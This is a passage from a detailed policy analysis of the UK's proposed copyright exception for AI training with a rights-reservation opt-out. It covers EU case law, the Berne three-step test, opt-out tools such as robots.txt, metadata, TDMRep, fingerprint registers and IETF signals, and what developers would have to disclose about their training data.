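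He discussed training anyway, for completeness. In his view, it involves copying protected works, which Article 4 generally allows. But he attached limits, according to Patrick Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, and a clause in a website's terms of use may count as one if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

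That last point can be reconciled with the Hamburg ruling, since both make a notice's effect depend on the technology available at the time. Software that could not interpret a legal notice in 2021 may do so easily in 2026. The same sentence on a website could therefore have had no legal effect when LAION came across it but bind a crawler now. This helps right holders who cannot write code, but it leaves everyone unsure when their notice took effect.

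The opinion does not bind the court, and the judges, who have begun deliberating, have set no date for judgment. They may well follow Szpunar and decline to answer the training questions, which would leave the EU without a binding ruling on whether Article 4 covers AI training. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had urged the court to be cautious. None of these decisions would have bound a British court interpreting option 3, though lawyers would have cited them.

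### One drawing, two copies

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing on her own website and reserves her rights there in an accepted machine-readable format. Another copy circulates on social media with no reservation attached. A UK start-up building a commercial image generator downloads both copies.

The exception does not cover the file from her website, because she has opted out (paragraph 80). The start-up's commercial purpose is no obstacle, and it has lawful access because she put the drawing on the open web. But if it trains on the file without a licence, it infringes her copyright (paragraph 77). She can refuse a licence or set a price for one, which is how the government expected the opt-out to encourage licensing (paragraph 78).

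The social media file is the problem that the government raised in paragraph 81. A machine-readable reservation would prevent the use of copies that carry it, but "other copies of the same work may exist" that do not. The government thought it "may be desirable" for the reservation to reach further, and asked in question 6 what a developer should have to do. The result depends on whether a reservation binds the copy or the work:

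| File | If a reservation binds the copy | If a reservation binds the work |
|---|---|---|
| From her website | Start-up needs a licence | Start-up needs a licence |
| From social media | No licence needed, if access was lawful | Start-up needs a licence |

If a reservation had applied only to a particular copy, the start-up could have deleted the website file, trained on the other copy and learned just as much about her fox. Her opt-out would have achieved almost nothing. Popular pictures are copied constantly, so this rule would have given the weakest protection to the artists with the most to lose.

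She might still argue that the start-up had no lawful access to the second file. That argument would probably fail if she had posted the file herself, and the platform's terms may have allowed the platform to license her posts for training. Her case would be stronger if a stranger had posted the file without permission, but the paper's definition of lawful access does not make clear whether she would win. The start-up would also have no easy way to tell who had posted it.

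If a reservation binds the work, she is much better protected, but the start-up has a harder job because it must "make efforts" to avoid "any expression of the same work". It could catch exact duplicates easily by comparing files, but a cropped version or somebody's photograph of the printed page would be harder to detect. It would also need a copy of the drawing for comparison, which it would not have if its crawler had obeyed the reservation and never downloaded the drawing from her website. A work-level opt-out therefore almost requires a shared register, in which right holders record a description or digital fingerprint of each reserved work.

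Parliament would also have had to decide who carries the risk of a mistake. Under current law, copying a work without permission infringes copyright even if the copier did not know that it was protected. That rule would make the Leeds start-up liable for every unmarked copy it missed. A defence for developers that had made reasonable efforts would be fairer to the start-up, but would leave the illustrator without a remedy for those copies. The phrase "make efforts" suggests that the government leaned towards such a defence, though it did not say so.

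### Timing, ownership and enforcement

#### Training already done

If the start-up had trained its model in January and the illustrator had opted out in March, the exception would have covered the copying done in January. Copyright restricts the act of copying, so on the most natural reading, her opt-out would have stopped new copies without affecting the existing model. If the start-up had kept her drawing and used it to train a second model in June, it would have made new copies, and the opt-out should have applied to those.

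Developers had copied much of the open web before the UK proposed any opt-out, so right holders can object that it would have come too late for many existing works. The government did not say whether the exception would also have covered copying done before it came into force.

Developers feared the opposite rule, and OpenAI worried about having to retrain its models repeatedly. That worry is reasonable if opt-outs must apply to finished models. Each picture slightly influences a great many of a model's weights, so an engineer cannot simply delete it. The dependable method is to retrain the model without it, and new reservations would arrive every day. Counting only reservations made before a work is copied would avoid this problem. The law could also require developers to check for new reservations before each major training run, which would give late opt-outs some effect without forcing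 developers to rebuild models already in use.

#### Several owners

Under the paper's proposal, the exception would not have applied to a work with several owners if "any of the right holders" had reserved their rights in an accepted format. One of a song's two co-authors could therefore have opted out for both.

Letting one co-owner opt out for the whole work protects owners who are wary of AI training, but it overrides those willing to allow it. A developer also cannot easily check whether the person who reserved the rights owns any of them. Requiring every owner to opt out would have been worse for creators, since anyone could have trained on the work if a single owner had failed to do so.

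The rule would not have helped a creator who no longer held any rights. The government acknowledged that a publisher or another company to which the creator had assigned or licensed the work would often have "ultimate control" over a reservation. If the illustrator had sold the copyright in her fox illustration to a publisher, the publisher would have decided whether to opt out, unless her contract gave her a say. In the LAION case, however, the appeal court accepted that an agency's opt-out could in principle protect the photographer, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*.

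#### Whole catalogues

Many creators license their work through collecting societies, which grant permission for thousands of members at once and share out the fees. The government thought it important that these societies could reserve their members' rights "effectively", but recognised that a society or picture library might find this difficult for a whole catalogue.

A collecting society can opt out only for members who have given it power over this use, and some members may want developers to train on their work. A society also does not usually control the websites where its members' works appear, so it cannot attach a notice to every file. A declaration covering its entire catalogue would therefore work only if a reservation applied to every copy of a work, and if developers could look up which works were in the catalogue.

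#### Ignored reservations

A developer that ignored a valid opt-out would have infringed copyright, and the right holder could have sued. The government asked what the consequences should be (question 7) and did not propose a new penalty.

The EU has gone further by requiring companies that provide general-purpose AI models there to have a policy for complying with opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and adds that regulators can have a model withdrawn from the European market. A regulator with those powers can act for thousands of small right holders who could not afford to sue.

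Under British law, the illustrator might have won damages for the download, but the model might have stayed on sale. The Getty judgment suggests that a model containing no copy of her drawing is not an infringing copy, so it would have been hard for her to have the model handed over or destroyed. Damages based on the licence fee for one drawing would be small. Unless courts awarded more for deliberate infringement, a developer might have found it cheaper to ignore opt-outs and pay the few people who sued.

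To enforce an opt-out, a right holder would first have had to discover the copying. Executives from the BBC and Sky criticised the proposed exception at a conference in June 2025. Piracy Monitor's *Should the UK open copyrighted works to unlicensed data mining* quotes the complaint that some consequences of an opt-out "are impossible to police". Google, however, told the consultation that right holders could already control their works online, and it supported an exception with rights reservation.

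Heise's *AI Training* reports that in the Hamburg case, the right holder had to prove that there was a machine-readable reservation, and the user had to prove that it had complied. A similar rule in the UK would have helped right holders such as illustrators, because only the developer has the records.

### Would it have breached the Berne Convention?

The British Copyright Council, which represents organisations of authors, performers, publishers and other right holders, argued that option 3 would fail the *three-step test*. This treaty rule allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the right holder.

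An exception has to pass every step of the test. Option 3 was weakest on the "special cases" step, because it let any company use every kind of work for any purpose. A World Trade Organization panel interpreted the same words in 2000, in a dispute over an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel said that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in scope and reach, and it ruled against the exemption partly because most bars and restaurants qualified. Option 3 would have been open to the whole AI industry, so it does not look narrow by that standard either.

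Right holders can argue, as they can against option 2, that the exception would conflict with normal exploitation because AI companies already buy licences and free copying would compete with those licences. They can then argue that it would prejudice creators, who would lose fees and might also have to compete with work the models produce.

Supporters can answer these objections by saying that the opt-out preserves the market. A publisher that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights, so the exception applies only to works whose owners have not objected. Supporters can also say that data mining is a special case because it is a particular technical use, meant to extract information rather than to let anyone enjoy the work. Szpunar found in his November 2026 opinion that Article 4 satisfied all three steps, even when it covers AI training. Option 3 closely followed Article 4, so this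 is the best legal support the option has received. However, the opinion came eight months after the government had stopped preferring option 3, and Szpunar thought the court did not need to reach that part of it.

Szpunar's view makes a breach less likely, in my reading of the treaties' wording, only if the opt-out really works.

The defence relies on right holders keeping their market, which they lose if they cannot opt out effectively. The exception would be much harder to defend if the illustrator's reservation covered only the file on her own website than if it protected the drawing wherever it appeared. It would also be much harder to defend if large publishers could manage the opt-out but individual artists could not.

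The illustrator could not have sued over even a clear treaty breach, because treaties do not create rights that people can enforce in British courts unless Parliament has put them into domestic law. Any challenge would have had to come from another government, most likely through the World Trade Organization. Few governments with data mining exceptions of their own would have had much reason to bring one.

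## Could creators have opted out in practice?

Under option 3, anyone who did not opt out would have lost the right to refuse. The plan therefore needed tools that an individual artist could use and that a developer's software would recognise. The UK government sorts the existing tools into three groups: instructions for a whole website, marks attached to a single file, and central registers. The fox drawing is a good test of all three, because one copy is on the illustrator's own website and others are on social media.

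### Instructions for a whole website

The most widely used tool is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's owner puts at the top level of the site. Web crawlers, the programs that visit pages and download their content, are supposed to read it before they fetch anything else. Website owners first used these files to guide search engines. The illustrator's might look like this:

```text
User-agent: GPTBot
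User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /gallery/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data. "Disallow: /" closes the whole site to them, because the path of every page begins with a slash. Google-Extended is a label that Google uses for some of its AI products, not a separate crawler, so the next two lines keep her gallery out of Google's AI training without removing it from search results. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, and the last line gives them all access.

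Because of that last line, the file would let a new crawler take everything, even one from a company she has never heard of. She could shut out all unnamed crawlers instead, but that would also shut out any small search engine she had forgotten to list.

Robots.txt lets a creator choose between crawlers and between parts of her site. In its consultation paper, the UK government complained that robots.txt could not recognise reservations attached to individual works or distinguish between uses, such as search indexing and generative AI. A rule can in fact name the address of a single picture, but it covers only the copy at that address. A site can also separate search from training if the crawler's operator provides a different name for each, as Google does, but operators don't have to do this.

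Only a site's operator can edit its robots.txt file, so an illustrator who posts her work on a social network cannot use it to opt out unless the network gives her a way to do so. Several popular hosting platforms now offer a tick box that blocks the common AI crawlers.

Robots.txt works only when a crawler visits, so it has no effect on existing copies. A developer may also never visit the site, because it can train on a dataset that another organisation has compiled. To keep her drawing out of the training data, the illustrator would also have needed to block that organisation's crawler before it visited.

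A site can also refuse to send its pages to AI crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, told the consultation that its AI Audit tool blocks crawlers "at the network level". In July 2025 it launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default and lets owners admit them for particular purposes, such as training or answering users' questions. This blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but only if Cloudflare can identify them.

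### Do crawlers obey?

By the time of the consultation, over half of news publishers were using robots.txt to block the main generative AI crawlers, according to the UK government. Blocking was less common on the web as a whole. *terms.txt* (2026), a paper that proposes a protocol for consent and payment, reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the text in a group of web collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. These are shares of text, not of sites, but they suggest that the material developers most wanted was being restricted fastest.

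The UK government cites Cloudflare figures showing that AI crawling increased fifteenfold in 2025, and that robots.txt files fully disallow AI crawlers more often than any other kind of crawler. *terms.txt* notes that sites name OpenAI's GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, both to block it and to allow it. Site owners evidently want different things, which is an argument for giving them a choice, though not for any particular default.

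It is harder to establish how often crawlers comply. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots behaved under increasingly strict instructions, from a request to crawl more slowly to a ban on the whole site. For the total ban, the researchers measured the share of each bot's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file a compliant bot would fetch, so a score of 1 meant full compliance.

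Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. Crawlers that gather data for search marketing had the best overall record, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, though individual bots varied widely. The AI bots' good record surprised the researchers, given the many complaints about such bots. But it is only weak evidence about training crawlers, because assistants and search crawlers mostly fetch pages to answer users' questions. The finding on strictness matters more for option 3, since an opt-out from training would usually have been a ban rather than a request to slow down.

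Other research has reached fairly similar conclusions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which compares the robots.txt files of reputable and misinformation sites, reviews earlier work. One study found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to spoofing, in which one bot uses another's name. Another found that major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, but that few sites had adopted newer signals such as "NoAI".

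In November 2026, figures circulated from the firm ScalePost, which had tracked more than 50 publisher properties and counted roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). This low share doesn't prove that the crawlers ignore the file, because a crawler needs to read robots.txt only occasionally, however many pages it fetches. And 0.15% of a billion is still 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to about 1,000 per property per day. The crawlers may have checked some sites constantly and others never, and the percentage doesn't show whether they fetched pages that were off limits.

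All these measurements can miss or misidentify crawlers, because researchers can usually identify a bot only by the name it gives. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, told the consultation that some AI developers were impersonating reputable bots or human readers, switching between IP addresses and getting past CAPTCHA tests. A crawler that successfully poses as a human looks like an ordinary visitor in the site's records. If it poses as a well-known company's bot, that company can be blamed for its behaviour.

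The consultation paper's statement that developers "generally respect" robots.txt is about right for well-known crawlers that identify themselves, but nobody has good figures for other crawlers. Robots.txt is a voluntary standard. Option 3 would have given it legal force wherever it counted as a valid reservation of rights.

### Marks attached to a single file

A creator can also put the reservation in the file itself. Image, music and e-book files can hold *metadata*, which is information about the file such as its author, owner and terms of use. Unlike robots.txt, a "no AI training" mark in the metadata can travel with the fox drawing to other websites, and it lets the illustrator reserve one picture while leaving another open.

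There is no single format for such a mark. Wolters Kluwer lists four standards that offer an opt-out, and they do not all use the same vocabulary. TDMRep and TDM·AI were built for the EU's data mining exception, while C2PA and IPTC PLUS are broader.

#### TDMRep

TDMRep, the TDM Reservation Protocol, works for websites and for individual files such as images and e-books, so a picture can have a different setting from the web page it appears on. Owners set a flag to 1 to reserve the right to mine their work, and can add a link to a policy with their terms, which may include payment. RELX, which publishes academic journals and sells data tools, recommended TDMRep to the consultation as "a simple and practical web protocol" that also helps developers find out how to get a licence.

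The technology industry dislikes the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep). Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* objects that French publishers developed it without balanced oversight, and that its signals can contradict robots.txt. For example, a site might set the TDMRep flag to 1, which reserves its rights, but admit GPTBot in robots.txt. The paper adds that TDMRep policies are legal terms in a technical format, and that a crawler cannot act on them across the whole web.

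Some developers may be unable to interpret a TDMRep policy, but they can still obey the flag. A conflict between that flag and robots.txt is also easier to resolve than the industry suggests, because legislators could specify which signal takes priority. The UK proposal came close to doing this, since a single reservation by a right holder in an accepted format would have been enough. A TDMRep flag would presumably have counted even if robots.txt allowed the crawler.

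#### Content Credentials

Content Credentials record a file's origin and editing history. They follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and carry a digital signature from the camera or software involved. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, told the consultation that creators could use them to attach a "do not train" tag that stays with the work "wherever it is published online". Several broadcasters and picture platforms also supported Content Credentials. A related protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) adds statements about rights.

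A camera's signature shows which device took a picture, but not who owns the copyright, which may belong to an agency. The Disruptive Competition Project treats this as a serious defect. It also warns that adding identities to files could expose journalists and dissidents, which is why C2PA left them out of its specification. The risk to dissidents is real if platforms or governments make identification compulsory. The ownership objection is weaker, because robots.txt, the industry's preferred tool, does not verify ownership either. Website operators can write the file, and they often do not own the pictures on their sites.

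#### Stripped and missing marks

Adobe's promise that the tag will stay with the work depends on platforms, many of which compress pictures on upload and discard the metadata. The Association of Photographers told the consultation that metadata "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable at a later date". Music companies had the same complaint about recordings that people dub into their own videos. The technology industry agrees that metadata gets stripped, but sees this as a reason not to require developers to look for marks in files, while creators see it as a reason to stop platforms from removing them.

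Section 296ZG of the CDPA already makes it unlawful to deliberately remove electronic information about ownership or terms of use, without authority, in order to facilitate infringement. The illustrator would probably struggle to use the section against a platform that discards metadata to save storage space, because the platform is not doing so to facilitate infringement.

She also cannot mark copies that other people make. If a reader photographs the fox in a printed book, the new file has the phone's metadata, not hers. Every copy that was online before she heard about AI training also lacks her mark.

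Works with several owners add another difficulty. The British Copyright Council pointed to the "multi-tier combination of copyright works" in films and sound recordings. A record label usually prepares a recording's files and metadata. Under the government's proposal, the composer could have reserved the rights in the song without the label's agreement, but she would have had no file in which to record the reservation. Ownership also changes, as the Disruptive Competition Project points out, and a reservation made in 2024 may name someone who sold the copyright in 2025.

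Some artists have used Glaze and Nightshade, programs that subtly alter a picture to protect its style from imitation or to disrupt what a model learns from it. These programs do not depend on the developer's cooperation, but they do not reserve the artist's rights, and a developer willing to respect the artist's wishes could not tell from them what those wishes were.

### Central registers

The remaining approach is for right holders to notify developers directly. Some AI companies accept such notices but may want one for each work, which is impractical for a photographer with thousands of pictures and dozens of companies to contact. A shared register would let right holders give notice once. The UK government cited Spawning.AI's "Do Not Train" registry as an example. Developers can also check their existing datasets against a register, so it can cover works they collected years ago with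 no metadata.

The most detailed plan for an opt-out register came too late for the consultation. In July 2026, a study for the European Commission concluded that an EU-wide register was technically feasible. It proposed a pilot that would link a central search tool to industry or national bodies that handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*).

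The plan relies on *fingerprinting*. Software calculates a code from the content of a file, such as the shapes in a picture, so nobody can strip the code out as they can with metadata. The study chose the International Standard Content Code, or ISCC, which has been an official standard since 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the procedure, which for the fox drawing would go like this:

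1. The illustrator's computer calculates the ISCC code. Free software can do it in a web browser, so she need not upload the drawing.
2. She creates a record in the register and opts out.
3. A developer obtains a copy of the drawing from anywhere on the web.
4. Its software calculates the code and looks it up in the register.
5. The register returns her opt-out, and the developer removes the file.

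The codes should still match after someone compresses, crops or slightly edits the picture, or changes its format. The creator can also change her mind by updating the record, which changes the status of every copy.

For the illustrator, this is much better than the other tools because it covers the social media copies that she cannot mark or withdraw. A developer can also compare the fingerprint without having seen the file on her website. But the study claims only that the code survives conversions and "near-identical copies", so a photograph of the printed page, taken at an angle, might well go undetected.

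The developer has to download the drawing before it can look it up, and downloading is already copying under section 17 of the CDPA. If a reservation covered every copy of a work, as the government thought might be desirable, the developer could infringe copyright just by checking whether it was allowed to use the drawing. To prevent this, Parliament would have had to permit a brief copy for checking. The EU study also describes a list of reserved websites that crawlers could consult before visiting, which avoids the problem for the illustrator's own site but not for social media.

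The register would not "adjudicate ownership" of works, according to the study quoted in Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. People could therefore register works that are not theirs, by mistake or to cause trouble, and the study includes procedures for disputes. A register would still suit works with several owners, because a composer could make an entry without controlling the label's files.

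Not all right holders have welcomed the idea of a register. The academic publishers' association STM objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a register would be expensive to build and maintain, and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The same is true of every opt-out. The Commission has not committed to building a register. According to OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, it will consider possible next steps, and a register would add to the existing tools, not replace them.

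### Who should do the work?

Most respondents who discussed machine-readable opt-outs wanted them standardised if the exception went ahead, but many of them opposed the exception. Their main practical objection was the burden on creators. An illustrator, for example, would have to learn which signals developers recognised, apply them on each platform where her work appeared, and watch for violations. A large publisher could give this work to its technical staff, but she would have to take time away from drawing to do it.

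Google and Meta replied that robots.txt was already a workable tool. Meta supported it "as a widely used and understood standard". Google (2025) described it as "an existing and effective opt out mechanism" and said that site owners overwhelmingly reported understanding it and being able to use it for their purposes. Many other AI firms preferred robots.txt because the alternatives were not yet developed or widely adopted.

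Google's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Google makes. Site owners can use robots.txt, and many news publishers, who control their own websites, do. But the feedback Google reported came from the people the tool was made for, and its evidence does not address illustrators whose drawings are on platforms they do not run. The argument about adoption is also partly circular, because creators have little reason to use marks that developers' software does not read.

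The European study is better evidence, since the EU has had an opt-out for several years. It found the existing mechanisms "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and in many cases not effective enough, according to Out-Law News. Developers had problems too, because their automated systems encountered contradictory signals. The creators were therefore largely right about the tools available during the consultation.

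The BPI, which represents British record labels, proposed using *automatic content recognition*, the technology that online platforms use to detect copyright music in uploads, to shift the burden from rights holders to AI developers. Developers would have to find out whether a file contained a protected work, who owned it and how to get permission. The BPI pointed out that the makers of Stable Audio Open, an AI music model, had used the technology to remove copyright music from a dataset before training.

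That example shows the method is practical for music, where labels can supply recordings for comparison. It would be much harder for drawings, blog posts and family photographs, because nobody has a reference collection of them all. Recognition software also detects only that two files match, so a developer would still need either a register of owners who object or a rule that every match requires a licence. The BPI's proposal fits better with such a rule, which would make it more a way to enforce existing law than to run an opt-out.

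The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British technology start-ups, said that many of them worried about the resources needed to apply technical standards, and that larger firms would cope better. The burden depends on the tool. Standard software can read a robots.txt file at almost no cost, but fingerprinting every item in a large dataset and looking each one up takes much more work. The developers consulted for the European study wanted automated checks that would not slow their systems down or cost too much. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's model on a small, specialised dataset would have far fewer items to check, and could ask the data's supplier to check them.

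Developers and individual creators have conflicting interests in the choice of opt-out tool. Robots.txt is the cheapest tool for developers but the least useful to individual creators, who would benefit most from a register with fingerprints, the most expensive option for developers. Better file formats will not remove this conflict. The consultation paper did not specify who would pay for the fingerprint matching.

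Respondents also disagreed about what the law should require. Many in the creative industries wanted damages when a developer ignores an opt-out signal, and court orders to remove works from datasets or models. The British Copyright Council and the Alliance for IP wanted criminal penalties for getting around a rights reservation. Most AI developers opposed writing a particular standard into law, arguing that it would soon be out of date. The Association of Illustrators worried that a compulsory standard could create "technical monopolies" and raise costs for its members. Adobe suggested that the government instead publish guidance listing suitable standards, much as the financial regulator does for banks.

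Some respondents warned that if opting out is unreliable, publishers may protect themselves by putting more of their work behind subscriptions, and readers and small businesses would lose access to material that is free today.

### The state of the standards in December 2026

#### The EU code of practice

The strongest existing commitment on opt-outs is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, companies that sign promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also promise to follow later versions of it if the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, shows that those versions are practical for both AI companies and content owners. They must also comply with other machine-readable signals that standards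 bodies adopt or that an EU process identifies, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed. Those that have not must still comply with the AI Act's duty to respect reservations, which the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026. The duty applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The UK government expects British right holders to benefit somewhat, since companies are likely to use the same technology everywhere. The illustrator may get more protection against American developers from EU law than option 3 would have given her, because option 3 was an exception for training in the UK.

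The European Commission also wants an agreed list of opt-out signals beyond robots.txt. It consulted on this from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* says the Commission planned to review the list at least every two years. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, from the picture agency association CEPIC, reports that the consultation assessed seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement, and the Commission delayed the next workshop. The Disruptive Competition Project complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, and argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose.

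Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, wants more material to be freely available, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the difficulty of opting out. Yet in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, it complained of "no agreed standard" and a lack of respect for existing tools. It proposed that the EU develop a standard and a register.

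#### The IETF's AI preferences

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences nearly two years ago to let websites state what AI companies may do with their content. It has two main documents. One defines terms such as "AI training". The other specifies how to attach a preference to content, and Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, give an example for robots.txt:

```text
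User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The illustrator could let any crawler visit her site while stating that she does not want its content used for AI training. She would no longer need to keep a list of crawlers, and her site could stay in every search engine.

Progress has been slow. In September 2025 the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the version of the definitions published that August, still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus. By November the members had nearly agreed on definitions of training and search, but they were still arguing about "inference", which covers what a model does after training, such as looking up a news article to answer a question. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes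 the dispute. The group's remit excludes enforcement, registers and auditing, so even a finished standard would leave compliance to others.

#### The shared training signal

Four large companies have moved ahead of the working group. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal to the IETF, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. It uses the existing robots.txt format but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go:

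```text
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) describes several limits of the signal. A general ban on all crawlers (`User-agent: *`) does not count as an objection to training, so a site that already has one must still add the new lines to object. The signal does not stop crawlers from visiting, and it does not cover search, live lookups for chatbot answers, or data that companies have already collected.

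Anthropic has begun to implement it but has given no completion date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and keeps its existing controls. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google sometime that year. Meta has made no commitment.

The proposal has no official status at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice because of the companies behind it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, objected that the companies had endorsed it before the IETF could review it, and that it treats training as permitted unless a publisher says otherwise. That default has no legal force in the UK, because leaving a line out of robots.txt does not grant a licence.

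Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, called the signal "window dressing", according to Abu-Fadel. The four companies have not promised to stop buying material from other firms' scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl, so they might not see a publisher's refusal if somebody else had gathered the pages. This is the most serious gap in the proposal, and the companies could close it by checking each site's signal before training on a dataset. The EU code does not clearly require them to honour the signal either. The code's commitment on new versions of robots.txt depends on the IETF's assessment, which this proposal does not yet have.

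#### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) also builds on robots.txt but is meant for owners willing to license their content on certain terms. A site can use it to state what a developer may do with its content and what it wants in return, such as payment or an acknowledgement. Several organisations have promoted it to the UK government since the consultation closed. RSL could save small publishers from answering enquiries one at a time, but, like a refusal, it works only if developers comply instead of taking the content anyway.

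On 25 November 2025 the government and a technical working group discussed tools for websites and individual files, including the IETF's work on robots.txt. Some members wanted a law requiring developers to respect signals in websites and files, while others wanted to leave room for industry and the standards bodies. In March 2026 ministers left the tools mainly to the market, offered to help develop best practice, and kept the need for regulation under review.

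## What would AI developers have had to disclose?

An opt-out is hard to enforce if outsiders can't see what a developer trained on. A photographer's website records may show that a crawler fetched her pictures, but not whether anyone trained on them, and she can seldom tell from the finished model. In its March 2026 impact assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited a collecting society's survey in which 22% of artists said developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure.

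She also needs this information to sell a licence. She cannot approach a company unless she knows it uses pictures like hers, and the company has little reason to pay for something it can take unnoticed. A court can force a developer to reveal its data, but she would have to sue first. People the department consulted said that right holders and developers were already spending "huge and prohibitive sums" on this stage of litigation.

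This is why the government promised not to introduce the exception without transparency measures. Its second reason was that businesses that buy AI tools could better judge their own legal risk if they knew where the training data came from.

### The measures on the table

UK law does not require AI developers to publish anything about the copyright works they train on. In section C.4 of the consultation paper, the UK government listed measures that could change this, without committing itself to any of them:

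- naming the specific works and datasets that a developer used;
- identifying web crawlers, including who owns them and why they collect content;
- keeping records;
- providing certain information on request;
- showing evidence of compliance with opt-outs.

In practice, developers would first have needed to keep records of their sources, because a company that has deleted its list cannot answer a request about a particular picture. The records would also have needed dates, because an opt-out would probably have stopped only copying that took place after it.

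None of the five measures would have revealed where the copying took place, which was the evidence that Getty lacked against Stability.

The duties could have applied to "AI firms and others conducting text and data mining", which might have included a laboratory searching for new drugs. The government asked separately whether copyright rules should vary with the purpose of a model or the size of the firm (question 29). It accepted that developers could have good reasons to withhold some information, such as trade secrets or the terms of a commercial contract. It also considered funding research into tools that would make disclosure easier.

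The government left most of the design to respondents. In questions 17 to 23, it asked whether developers should disclose their sources at all, in how much detail, what they should reveal about crawlers, what would be proportionate, what disclosure would cost, whether it needed regulation, and what respondents thought of the EU's approach.

### One training set at three levels of detail

Suppose a British company trains an image generator on 200 million pictures. The company finds 120 million of them through a public dataset of web links, collects 60 million from 300,000 websites with its own crawler, and licenses 20 million from a picture agency. The crawler copies 40 pictures from the small website of a photographer who also has several hundred pictures on a social network.

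| Level of detail | What she could find out | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | That the company trained on photographs from the web | Low: a few pages of text |
| Datasets and websites | Whether the crawler took pictures from her site, and which public dataset to search | Moderate: a record of every source, which competitors could also read |
| Individual works | Which of her pictures the company used, and where it got them | High, especially if the company must identify every owner |

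She cannot act on the general summary, but the list of datasets and websites is much more useful. She can search the public dataset for links to her site, and if her site is on the crawler's list, she knows whom to ask for payment. But she could not learn from the social network's name whether the company had taken pictures from her account. The list also has to be complete. If the company names only the largest tenth of the sites it crawled, it will leave out 270,000 of them, probably including hers.

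Rights holders would benefit most if developers had to list each work they used, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought this "may be unfeasible". Developers responding to the consultation said that one item can contain several works with different owners, that reliable metadata is often missing, and that they do not train on everything they collect. The Startup Coalition added that software could not identify works accurately enough, so people would have to check.

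These objections are good ones against a list of works and their owners, but much weaker against a list of files. LAION published billions of web addresses, so a company that keeps its addresses could publish 200 million. At about 200 bytes per entry, the list would take 40 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The photographer could search it for her own site even if the company had never worked out who she was. She would still miss copies that other people had posted elsewhere, unless the company also let her search by image.

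The need to protect trade secrets is a better argument against publishing such a list. A rival could use it to rebuild much of the training set, and would learn how the company had chosen its material. The company might reasonably object to that even if the list cost nothing to produce.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act is the best guide to what British developers would have had to publish. In the impact assessment, the department assumed that the transparency measures under option 3 would be "broadly aligned" with comparable EU rules. The measures might have applied to models developed abroad, although the exception itself would have imposed no new copyright conditions on those models. In that case, a British photographer could have learned that an American company had trained on her work, but she would not have gained any right to sue it in the UK.

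Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* appeared in July 2025. According to the UK government, providers must give:

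- the types of data, such as text or images, with the size of each and when they acquired it;
- the main public datasets, with a link or other identifier for the large ones;
- the names and purposes of their crawlers, and the kinds of content these collected;
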